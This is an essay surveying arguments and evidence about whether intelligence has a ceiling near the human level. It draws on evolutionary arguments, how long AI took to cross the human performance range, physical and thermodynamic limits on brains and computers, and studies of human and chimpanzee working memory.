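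James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), thinks that intelligence has permanently levelled off. He follows the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted language among the eight major transitions in the history of life. Miles argues that cleverer mammals are better at cheating one another, which keeps their groups small. Humans escaped this limit once their brains could share concepts, and they began to cooperate in groups of thousands. From then on, culture held groups together and natural selection no longer favoured cleverer people. Miles concludes that no naturally evolved mind anywhere will be much more intelligent than ours, and expects aliens to have an average IQ of around 100.

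Selection has probably not stopped. Yudkowsky cites a claim that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold after farming began, although much of that change may involve traits like the ability to digest milk and wheat. Even if Miles is right, he has only explained why evolution stopped improving brains, and an engineer could continue to improve them.

### Whether the step from ape to human can happen again

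Vinding's main objection is that the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans came from steps that a species can take only once, such as acquiring a symbolic language that can express any amount of science, or acquiring technology that each generation improves. Once physics exists, people can only improve it, and its predictions of the planets' positions are already very accurate. These steps also took thousands of years and happened among people with much the same brains. If so, we shouldn't expect a better brain alone to produce a second gap of the same size.

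Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, answers the goldfish comparison by arguing that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. People can understand abstract ideas, and already have several sciences of the mind. The technology writer Ramez Naam adds that we can work out the limits of even a computer built around a star from the energy it could use and the time its signals would take. Both are right that we would not be in the goldfish's position. But we could know a mind's limits without being able to follow its thoughts, just as anyone can measure how much electricity a chess computer uses without seeing why it moved its rook.

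In 2013, Yudkowsky worked through the objection that the jump from animals to humans could happen only once, including replies to it and responses to those replies. The more of our success comes from large populations and writing, the less comes from the individual brain. But writing helps only a brain that can use it. Even if engineers linked chimpanzees' brains so that skills passed directly between them, the chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra.

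Even if sharing knowledge is a threshold we have already crossed, we may be only 1% of the way past it, because people can't copy a skill into someone else's head or make a thousand duplicates of Einstein, and AI systems could do things like this. An objector could answer that the first 1% was worth more than the other 99% will be. For example, a thousand people who share a little knowledge might outdo a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share everything would still lose to a hundred million who share a little. Yudkowsky points out that printing, and the industrial revolution that followed, seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which is hard to explain if the first step was worth the most.

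He concedes that growth records alone can hardly settle this. He thinks humans have crossed some real thresholds, but that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed them all. Future minds might expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own code or carry out extremely long chains of reasoning without a mistake. People who think humans already have universality would deny that any higher step remains, but Vinding's objection doesn't depend on their view.

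Vinding's objection weakens the argument from apes. If much of the gap between apes and humans came from culture, the gap is a poor guide to how much a better brain would add, and the "similarly large effect" in the conclusion becomes a guess. But his objection is no reason to think the gains from a better mind would be small. He is mainly arguing against the idea that a single AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, and someone could agree with him about that and still expect minds far better than ours.

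### Whether human power comes from biology or technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the species scale in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. They prefer to compare power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ very little from ancient humans in biology, yet they can alter the climate. In that sense, they write, we are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. They see AI as another technology that people will use to extend their abilities, and they deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who work with its help.

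This convincingly explains the difference between ancient and modern humans. It doesn't explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because apes that receive more teaching than a human child still don't reach the child's level. Technology gave people most of their power, but something in their brains allowed them to develop that technology.

The comparison with our ancestors also supports the idea that there is room above us. If the same brains could gain this much from better tools and knowledge, what people can do today is unlikely to be the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it is, and they expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. But they disagree with Yudkowsky about whether machines will far outperform people. They think the main human disadvantage is speed, which matters for few tasks. They accept that in chess a human partner can hardly improve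 on the machine's moves, but they think chess is unusual and expect people to remain competitive at tasks such as forecasting elections.

### How wide the human range is

People often differ widely in measured performance, although Yudkowsky's line puts the village idiot almost next to Einstein. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, gives several examples. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The human range usually goes down to zero, because some people can't do a given task at all.

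Vinding makes a similar comparison in chess, using Elo ratings. A beginner might have a rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. By these figures, the gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. The estimate for perfect play is uncertain, and chess is only one game.

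Other measurements make people look more alike. In the forum discussion *how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, the essayist Gwern cites the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1935 compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities measured in natural units, including running. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. Practice may explain part of the contrast with chess and research, because people differ enormously in how much they have practiced those.

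The same discussion mentions a rare experiment that gave one learning task to several species. The table shows how many trials the subjects needed to learn to find the odd one out in a set of objects.

| Learners | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 |
| Children aged four to six | 760 |
| The best human group | 138 |

The children needed 710 fewer trials than the monkeys, and the best human group needed 622 fewer than the children, so the two gaps look about equal. But in ratios, the children learned about twice as fast as the monkeys, and the best group more than five times as fast as the children. The spacing in every drawing of the species scale likewise depends on whether the artist has differences or ratios in mind. These figures come from a single small 1960s study, and part of the gap between the two human groups is due to age.

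Human brains are very similar, yet people perform very differently. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggests that much of this variation may come from harmful mutations that damage a shared design. She compares people to rocket cars that all have the same design, though some can barely move because a part is broken. The owner of a slow car can fix it in an afternoon, but an inventor whose own first car is just as slow might need two centuries to build a rocket car. If so, the similarity between human brains doesn't mean that an engineer who has built a poor mind is close to building a brilliant one.

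In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander considered several explanations for why people differ so much at skills such as chess. In one, he compared the brain to a powerful gaming computer that a child's parents have locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. The child needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Our brains may play chess in a similarly inefficient way, and good players may have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power. If that is right, a mind designed for abstract work could do far better with the same resources.

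Alexander also took seriously the possibility that Hofstadter was right, and that Einstein is as far from an average person as the average person is from a mouse. He compared humans with whales, whose ancestors grew from the size of a horse to that of a whale within a few million years once larger bodies became workable. If Hofstadter was right, AI would need a long time to cross the human range. But evolution would also have increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up. A wide human range is therefore compatible with a great deal of room above it.

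### How quickly machines crossed the human range

People have used the species scale to forecast that AI would go from poor to brilliant human thinking very quickly. In Alexander's version, AI reaches the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. Yudkowsky made a less specific forecast in 2013. He imagined that engineers had taken eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as Homo erectus, an early human species, and wrote that he would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to match modern humans.

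Older AI systems usually took decades to cross the range of human performance. The times below come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pieces on Go, ImageNet image classification and the strategy game StarCraft. The figure for checkers is from the group's page on the human range.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
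| Chess | Beginner to better than the best player | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Good amateur to one of the best players | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best player | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Naming what is in a photograph | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

These systems had narrow skills, and a general system might behave differently. Language models are a better test because they can attempt almost any written task. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote fluent sentences but soon became incoherent. In 2023, GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, although Narayanan and Kapoor note that the exam mostly tests memorised knowledge. In July 2025, two systems based on language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest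 for the world's best school students. By October 2026, OpenAI's models were solving research problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve.

In mathematics, the crossing took about seven years counting from GPT-2. Yudkowsky thinks AI arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, and counting from there it took a little over two years. Both periods are much shorter than the time machines needed in chess, but much longer than a day. The crossing as a whole has no single date, because of the uneven mix of abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

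In 2025 someone wrote on X that Yudkowsky's chart, with its tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, at least partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that AI had still crossed it in about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, and that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject. He later explained that his mistake was about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and he did not retract anything about the space above Einstein.

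He can consistently say this, because the picture combines a claim that the human range is narrow with a claim that the line continues far to the right. A slow crossing of that range by machines is evidence against the first claim, at least if they advance at a steady pace, but it doesn't show where the line ends.

Machine progress might also have slowed within the human range, which could be a sign of a nearby ceiling. In Ord's simple model of levelling off, a ceiling just above human level would slow progress severely before machines reached that level. But the training data could also explain any slowdown, since ordinary writing is much easier to collect than brilliant writing.

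Chess is one of the few fields with ratings that go back far enough to check whether machines' progress slowed after they passed humans. AI Impacts gives machine ratings of about 800 in 1957, 2,902 in 2006, when programs passed the highest human rating, and 3,558 in 2020. The earliest rating is rough, and Elo points are not units of intelligence. But on these figures, chess programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 points a year afterward.

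## Limits that size, energy and evolution set on brains

Brains have not improved the way chess programs have. Neuroscientists have quantified several of the physical limits that Good suspected, such as noisy neurons. The science writer Douglas Fox collected much of their work in his Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). In his account, every obvious way to improve a brain makes something else about it worse.

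### Why a bigger brain brings smaller gains

More neurons need more energy, and the adult human brain already uses about ten times as much energy as the body's average for the same weight of tissue. In newborns, the brain uses 60% or more of the body's energy at rest.

Extra neurons also have to connect to the rest. If every neuron kept links to a fixed share of all the others, a brain with 100 times as many neurons would need 10,000 times as many links. Real brains limit the number of links, especially between distant neurons. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) reports that two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly connected, compared with about one in a million for distant neurons. Larger brains also divide into more specialised areas, with dense wiring inside each area and little between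 them. Mark Changizi, a neurobiologist whom Fox interviewed, thinks this specialisation is mostly a way of coping with the wiring problem, though researchers long regarded it as a mark of intelligence.

Even sparse long-distance wiring fills more and more of the brain as it grows. Grey matter contains the cells and their local circuits, and white matter contains the long fibres between areas. Suppose the number of long fibres grows in proportion to the volume of grey matter, G, and their average length grows with the width of the brain, which is roughly the cube root of G. The volume of white matter, W, should then grow as

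W ∝ G × G^(1/3) = G^(4/3).

The cortex is also slightly thicker in larger brains, which lowers the expected exponent for the growth of white matter relative to grey matter to about 1.23. Measurements from 59 mammal species show the same exponent. White matter fills 44% of the human cortex, and if people had ten times as much grey matter and followed the same rule, it would fill about 57%. This larger share would be a burden, but it would hardly rule out a brain of that size.

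Delay is a worse problem. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Axons, the fibres that carry neurons' signals, are faster when they are thicker, but according to Fox, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and raises its speed by only about 40%. By that rule, doubling the speed takes an axon four times as wide, which uses four times the energy and has sixteen times the volume of a thinner one of the same length. In a brain twice as wide, the axon must also be twice as long, so keeping the same delay would take eight times the energy and 32 times the volume per axon. The extra volume would push the parts of the brain further apart and lengthen the axons again. Axons are thicker in larger brains, but not by enough to keep the delays constant.

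How large a brain can grow before it reaches these limits depends on how it is built. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as the brain does, but Jon Kaas and colleagues found in 2007 that cortical neurons in primates hardly grow. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons. A rodent brain with twice the mass of another has only 60% more neurons. By Fox's figures, a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a person, whose brain weighs 1.4 kilograms. A biologist who had studied only rodents could therefore have reasonably argued that a brain like ours was impossible.

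### Why neurons cannot shrink much further

Smaller neurons can be packed closer together, which shortens the distance signals travel, but if neurons are too small, noise makes their signals unreliable. A neuron fires when ion channels, protein valves in its membrane, open and let charged atoms through. Heat alone can open a channel. A stiffer channel would open by accident less often but take more energy to operate, so neurons use many loose channels and rely on the accidental openings averaging out. A thin axon has room for fewer channels, and below a certain width, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal that travels the length of the fibre.

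Published figures for that width differ, mostly because they refer to different stages of failure. Simon Laughlin told Fox that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 150 to 200 nanometres. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, which quotes a 2005 paper by Laughlin and two colleagues, gives 150 nanometres as the critical width for one common type of cortical neuron in mammals. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, report that false signals disrupt communication once axons narrow to 80 to 100 nanometres. The local branches of such neurons average about 300 nanometres, so they could shrink to a third of their width at most, and some pain fibres are already close to the minimum.

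These results come from simulations, because it is very hard to record from inside so thin a fibre. Faisal and Laughlin modelled each channel's random behaviour and repeatedly sent the same pattern of signals down the axon. In a squid-type axon 200 nanometres wide, about one false signal appeared each second, and the timing of the genuine signals varied. After two millimetres, each signal carried about 2.6 bits of information, down from 3.5 at the start. Other parts of a neuron have their own minimum size. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that compartments less than two micrometres across fire spontaneously about 30 times a second and probably lack room for the mitochondria needed to power this activity.

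Precise signalling takes a lot of energy in a brain of any size. The ratio of signal to noise grows with the square root of the number of channels, so doubling it takes four times the channels and four times the energy. Laughlin and Sejnowski therefore think that unreliable neurons are probably a sign of efficiency, since spreading information over many noisy cells takes less energy than sending it through a few precise ones. Limited energy also keeps the brain from using its wiring at full capacity. The long fibres of the human cortex could together carry about a terabit a second, but the energy supply allows the average cortical neuron less than one signal a second.

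These findings make it plausible that evolution could not have made human brains enormously better by adjusting the size of their parts, but they don't establish a maximum. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects only that each further improvement will bring a smaller benefit. Gerhard Roth, whom Fox also interviewed, points to a different sign that brains may be close to their best. The brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, yet their circuits for vision, smell and navigation share the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages evolve the same arrangement, there may be little left to improve. But all these brains are made of neurons, so the similarity is evidence only about the best way to arrange neurons.

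### What a better brain would have cost our ancestors

Some improvements look so easy that it is odd evolution has not made them. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues enhanced memory by giving animals more of a receptor involved in learning. No natural population is known to have this change. The usual explanation is that the change must have a drawback, and there are many possible ones.

The best-known limit on human brain size is birth. A wider pelvis would let larger heads through but would make walking upright less efficient. Mothers could instead give birth to babies with smaller heads that kept growing for longer, but a long childhood was dangerous because of predators and parasites. A bigger brain also has to compete for energy with the heart, liver, kidneys and gut, which use a lot of it too.

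Some mental traits are also best in moderation, and a small model shows why. Suppose that working on a problem for t seconds yields a benefit F(t), which rises quickly at first and then flattens out, and that switching to a new problem takes T seconds. The average benefit per second is

F(t) / (t + T).

If t seconds on a task yield an average reward of F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), and switching to another task takes five seconds, the best time to switch is after about three seconds. Persisting for ten seconds yields 36% less reward per second overall, and persisting for twenty yields 62% less. A drug that lengthens concentration would therefore help people who are easily distracted and hurt those who already concentrate for about the right time. Experiments have found similar results. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance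 only among people with lower IQs. In 2009 Farah and colleagues found that amphetamines helped weak performers on a word-association task but hindered strong ones.

A machine would also have to choose when to give up, because the task requires that choice. But the peak in this model is the best level of persistence, not a limit on speed. A mind that did everything ten times as fast, including switching, would still have a best time to stop, but it would get ten times as much done per second.

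Extreme abilities sometimes come with weaknesses. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory had no limit that Luria could find. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at recognizing faces, because he noticed every change of expression and each one made the face look different. Many savants, people with one spectacular skill, have serious difficulties with other things. These cases do not prove that the brain has a fixed total capacity and that anyone with more of one ability must have less of another.

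The blogger Kaura disputes this in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and to Erik Hoel, who had argued that a mind can only become more general by getting worse at particular things. Generally, people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at the others, and some savants manage well in the rest of life. Both facts would be hard to explain if thinking well in one way necessarily interfered with thinking well in another. Kaura thinks other savants struggle because a large random change to a working brain usually breaks something. I wouldn't count Shereshevskii's case as further support for the budget theory, because he was only one person.

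### When an engineer can beat evolution

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the puzzle into a test for any proposed human enhancement. They ask why, if it really is an improvement, we have not already evolved that way, and they accept three kinds of answer.

The trade-offs that limited our ancestors' brains have changed. Surgeons can now deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. Food was often scarce for our ancestors, but many people now have too much. A treatment that gave people more mental energy by burning more calories would have been dangerous then but would sell very well today. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does.

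Another answer is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people also want other things, such as proofs and vaccines. Kaura thinks this difference matters a great deal for intelligence. In a group, being likeable and relying on cleverer friends can be a greater advantage than being clever, and human thinking has many biases that help with social life but make reasoning less accurate.

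Finally, evolution may have been unable to reach the better design. It has to build on existing parts, and it lacks many of the materials and tools that engineers use. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this explanation, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still cannot do with the best equipment.

They were writing about changes to human bodies, but all three answers apply more strongly to computers. A data centre's energy use and size aren't limited by how much food an animal can gather or by the width of a pelvis, its owners choose what it is for, and its circuits contain materials that no animal uses for thinking. So where evolution stopped is weak evidence of where engineers will have to stop. It is unclear whether engineers can match evolution's skill, and they are still far behind on energy efficiency.

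### Which limits apply to machines

The table compares the limits on brains with those on computers. Its figures come from Fox, from Laughlin and Sejnowski, from Jacob Cannell's forum post *Brain Efficiency*, and from *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026).

| Limit | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to 100 metres a second | About half the speed of light |
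| Size | About 1.4 kg, inside a skull | As many buildings as the owner can afford |
| Power | About 20 watts | A gigawatt at the largest sites |
| Wiring | 40–60% of the volume, in three dimensions | Up to 90% of a chip, in a few flat layers |
| Passing on what it has learned | Years of teaching | An exact copy, memories included |

Signals travel so much faster in wires than in brains that delays barely limit a computer's size. The fastest signals in a brain cover about 10 centimetres in a thousandth of a second. A signal in a wire could travel 150 kilometres in that time, so a computer could be the size of a large city without having longer delays than a brain, though how faster signals would affect thinking is a separate question.

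Wiring also limits machines, and so far they handle it worse than brains do. Cannell imagines a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work, running a network with as many connections as a brain. Fetching the strength of every connection from memory chips three centimetres away would use about 3,000 joules each time, or 300 kilowatts at 100 times a second. A brain stores the strength of each connection in the connection itself, which Cannell estimates makes its long-distance traffic about 10,000 times more efficient.

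Kelly argued that engineers cannot optimise every dimension of a mind at once, so a machine that does everything will do nothing very well. Kaura agrees that they cannot optimise everything, but argues that a machine needs only to beat people at the tasks that matter. It might also switch its abilities on and off to suit the job, whereas a person whose good memory gets in the way of new ideas cannot turn it off. Other limits apply to every possible mind. A commenter on the post gives the example that sorting N items by comparing them takes on the order of N log N steps. Genewein and colleagues list more limits, including the speed of light and the maximum amount of information that a given space can hold. They think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts whole collectives of AI systems.

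Neil Lawrence has argued that people build deep models of the world, and of each other, because they can take in and give out so little information. This limit might be useful, since a machine without it might never need to build such models. Genewein and colleagues reply in their report that AI models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but they still consider the question open.

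### How close the brain is to the thermodynamic limit

Thermodynamics does set a hard limit on one thing that ordinary computers do constantly, which is to erase information. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

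A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits a second.

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and estimated that the brain's computation is equivalent to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) a second. He judged that 10¹⁵ a second was more likely than not enough to match human performance. Dividing the number of possible erasures a second by 10¹⁵ gives about seven million erasures for every operation.

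An operation is a step in a calculation, and the number of physical erasures it involves depends on the hardware, so the comparison doesn't show that the brain is seven million times less efficient than it could be. Carlsmith's figure is also an estimate of the arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's job, which may be very different from what neurons physically do. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, says that we are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes and cannot state the problem of its efficiency precisely.

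Cannell nevertheless argues that brains are close to the practical limit. A switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy would be wrong about half the time, and a reliable one needs about 50 times as much. Signals also lose energy in every nanometre of wire. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, does something like multiplication by letting charged particles through, and it needs about 100,000 of them for eight-bit accuracy. Cannell estimates that the wiring and the synapses would each need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that the whole brain uses about 10 watts. He concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. A smaller brain could lose less energy in its wiring, but it would be harder to keep cool. A brain a tenth as wide, with the same power and no active cooling, would reach about 900 °C.

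Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain was about a million times less efficient than physics allows. If so, hardware could still improve a great deal after machines match people. If Cannell is right, most of the possible efficiency gains will already have been made by the time chips match the brain, and progress after that will be slower.

The main reply, a post called *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepts that reliable switches must hold more energy but points out that a well-designed machine could recover most of it afterwards. No law requires multiplication to use large numbers of particles, and a digital circuit could in principle multiply two eight-bit numbers with less than a ten-thousandth of the energy in Cannell's figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance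 without using energy. Superconducting wires or optical links might one day come closer to this ideal on Earth, but whether they are practical is an engineering question.

Cannell replied in the comments that he had meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He doubts that reversible computing, the alternative, will be practical soon, and notes that hardly anyone works on it. With that qualification, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The brain may well be near the best possible for its size, temperature and wasteful way of signalling, but it is nowhere near the thermodynamic limit.

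### More power instead of more efficiency

Computers could outperform the brain even if none could ever be more energy-efficient, because they can use more power. A petrol engine is not much more efficient than human muscle, but a lorry carries more than a porter because it burns more fuel. At the brain's own efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre could do the work of 50 million brains.

Cannell's figures support the same conclusion. He estimates that an artificial brain with equally efficient parts, running a thousand times faster than ours, would use about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four or five electric kettles. It would be far too hot at the size of a human head, so its builders would have to spread it out and accept longer wires, but they would have room to do so. In a discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a commenter argues that energy is a tight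 constraint. If the whole world's power, which the commenter puts at just under 5 terawatts, went to human-level AIs that used 20 kilowatts each, it would support only 250 million of them, though that would still be a very large number of experts working without sleep.

Better software can also reduce the energy a task needs, because Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for each erasure but not the number of erasures it takes to prove a theorem. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Cannell thinks the brain's algorithms are efficient too, but calls that part of the case "softer and less quantitative". When a critic took the brain-efficiency argument to mean that AI could never go far beyond humans because they are already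 near the cap, Cannell replied that he certainly did not believe that.

Extra power helps only if it is used well. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies of a system does not make any single copy more intelligent. If every small gain in ability requires several times as much computing, progress will be slow even with enormous data centres. Good's worry about organising an oversized brain or firm could also apply to 50 million brains' worth of hardware, although large firms do build airliners, which no employee could build alone.

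## Working memory and how many things a mind can relate at once

A more powerful brain, or a thousand brains side by side, might still be unable to think about many things at once. Working memory is the small store that holds and relates what a mind is currently thinking about, such as the digit to carry in a sum or the beginning of an unfinished sentence. If the size of this store limits how complicated a single thought can be, a mind with a larger one might understand things that no person can. The usual reply is that people can get around this limit by writing things down.

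### From seven items to four

The simplest way to measure working memory is to read out a list of digits and ask people to repeat it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the usual limit at about seven items, give or take two. People can stretch that limit by repeating the list silently, which can keep about two seconds of speech in memory, and by grouping items into chunks. A chunk is several items learned as one unit. It takes only one place in working memory, so someone who recognizes the digits 1, 9, 4, 5 as a famous date uses one place instead of four.

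With practice, grouping can greatly increase the number of items a person can recall. One participant in a training programme learned to turn digits into historical dates and, after 86 sessions, could recall 90 digits presented at one a second. The experimenters chose digits that suited the participant's knowledge of history. The participant's working memory is unlikely to have become a dozen times larger.

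Experimenters who want to measure the store itself have to stop people from rehearsing and grouping the items, for example by showing them too briefly. This lowers the estimate. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan (2010) estimates that the central store holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, a report on a meeting held in November 2024, still gives the same range.

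Psychologists disagree about why the limit is so low. Some think that memories fade within seconds, some that all the items share a fixed resource, and some that the items interfere with one another. All three explanations concern how human brains store things, and none is a reason to expect a different kind of mind to stop at four too.

### How many variables people can relate

Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that the limit on how many items people can keep active in working memory is related to the limit on how many relationships between items they can keep active while reasoning. The second limit rises during childhood. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

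In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues looked for the limit on how many variables adults can relate at once. Each problem had a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic and a description to complete so that it matched the graph. The 30 participants were academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this sort of data. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate might also be larger for iced cakes than for plain ones. Each further variable adds another comparison between differences.

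Halford's team chose interactions because they are hard to split into easier parts. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, a later paper that reused the task, gives the same reason: nobody can interpret an interaction correctly from only some of its variables. So that the harder problems wouldn't simply involve more reading, Halford's team compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had about the same amount of text and the same total number of bars.

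The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports a study of people who read bar graphs of interactions for a living. They were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. A typical comment at the four-way level was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." The five-way graphs needed 32 bars, twice as many as the four-way ones, so some of the final drop may be due to their size.

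The experiment measured how much experts can take in at once, but people can work out a good deal more than that. Mathematicians routinely prove things about spaces with five dimensions or five hundred. They can't picture these spaces, so they use algebra, which lets them deal with a few symbols at a time. The university quotes Halford as concluding from the experiment that we would not be able to understand a world with five dimensions, which seems too strong.

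The limit matters because possible interactions multiply much faster than variables do. Among n variables, the number of groupings with two or more members is

2ⁿ − n − 1.

Four variables can form 11 groups of two or more (six pairs, four triples and the full set), and ten variables can form 1,013. Someone who can relate four variables at once could in principle go through the 375 groups of ten variables that have no more than four members. The other 638 are too big for that person to consider all at once. This limit matters little in many systems, because most of the parts hardly affect one another. For example, a mechanic can understand a car's brakes without thinking about its radio.

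People also have two general ways of coping, which *Planning Following Stroke* calls segmentation and chunking. Segmentation means splitting a task into smaller parts and doing them in turn. Chunking, when applied to ideas, means treating a relationship as a single thing. Velocity relates three quantities, because it is distance divided by time, but a driver reads it off a dial as one number. The driver can't tell from that number alone how the velocity would change if the same trip took longer. To work that out, the driver has to unpack the chunk, which then takes up three places again.

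### The chimpanzee who beat the students

If much of the difference between people and apes comes from how many things each can relate at once, apes should have a smaller working memory than people. The best-known experiment on the subject seemed to find the opposite.

Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught six chimpanzees the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. They then compared the best of the mothers, Ai, and the best of the young, her son Ayumu, with nine university students. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random places on a touch screen. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to move around the screen.

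When the numerals were shown for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students got about 80% of the trials right. Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown* reports that at 210 milliseconds the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%. Ai did worse than the average student and, like the students, became less accurate as the display time got shorter. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

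But the chimpanzees had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had only one session. Ayumu had also spent a long time on an easier version of the task. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and they became as accurate as Ayumu. The following year, two students trained by Cook and Wilson did better than him. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, put the two students' score at 90%. Four trained people are a small sample, but they show that some humans can do what Ayumu did.

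It is also doubtful that the task measures working memory in the sense that matters here. Inoue and Matsuzawa themselves compared Ayumu's ability to eidetic imagery, a detailed mental picture that some children can keep for a while after seeing a scene. A subject with such a picture only has to read the numerals off it. Read and colleagues suspect that something even simpler may help, such as an after-image on the retina. However, Ayumu could pause for several seconds before answering, which is a long time for an after-image to last. Either way, the task requires a subject to relate things to one another much less than Halford's cake problems do.

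### Whether apes can hold only two or three things

The anthropologist Dwight Read thinks apes hold far less in working memory than we do. In *Working Memory* (2008), he argues that chimpanzees can deal with only two concepts at a time, or three at most. His evidence is mainly how they crack nuts.

To crack a nut at Bossou in Guinea, a chimpanzee has to find a loose stone to serve as an anvil, put the nut on it and hit the nut with another stone. That makes three objects to keep in mind. None of the 22 chimpanzees under three years old could do it. Seven of the 29 older ones could not do it either, although they had watched others do it for years. A seven-year-old female would put the nut on the anvil and hit it with her hand or foot, using only two of the three objects. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, the anvils are tree roots and flat rocks that don't move, and all the chimpanzees there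 crack nuts. Read thinks a fixed anvil takes up no place in working memory, which leaves only two objects to keep in mind.

Captive chimpanzees fail to learn nut-cracking about as often as the wild chimpanzees at Bossou. In three experiments that Read cites, 13 of 16, three of five and two of three captive animals learned to crack nuts. The total is 18 of 24, or 75%, compared with 76% at Bossou.

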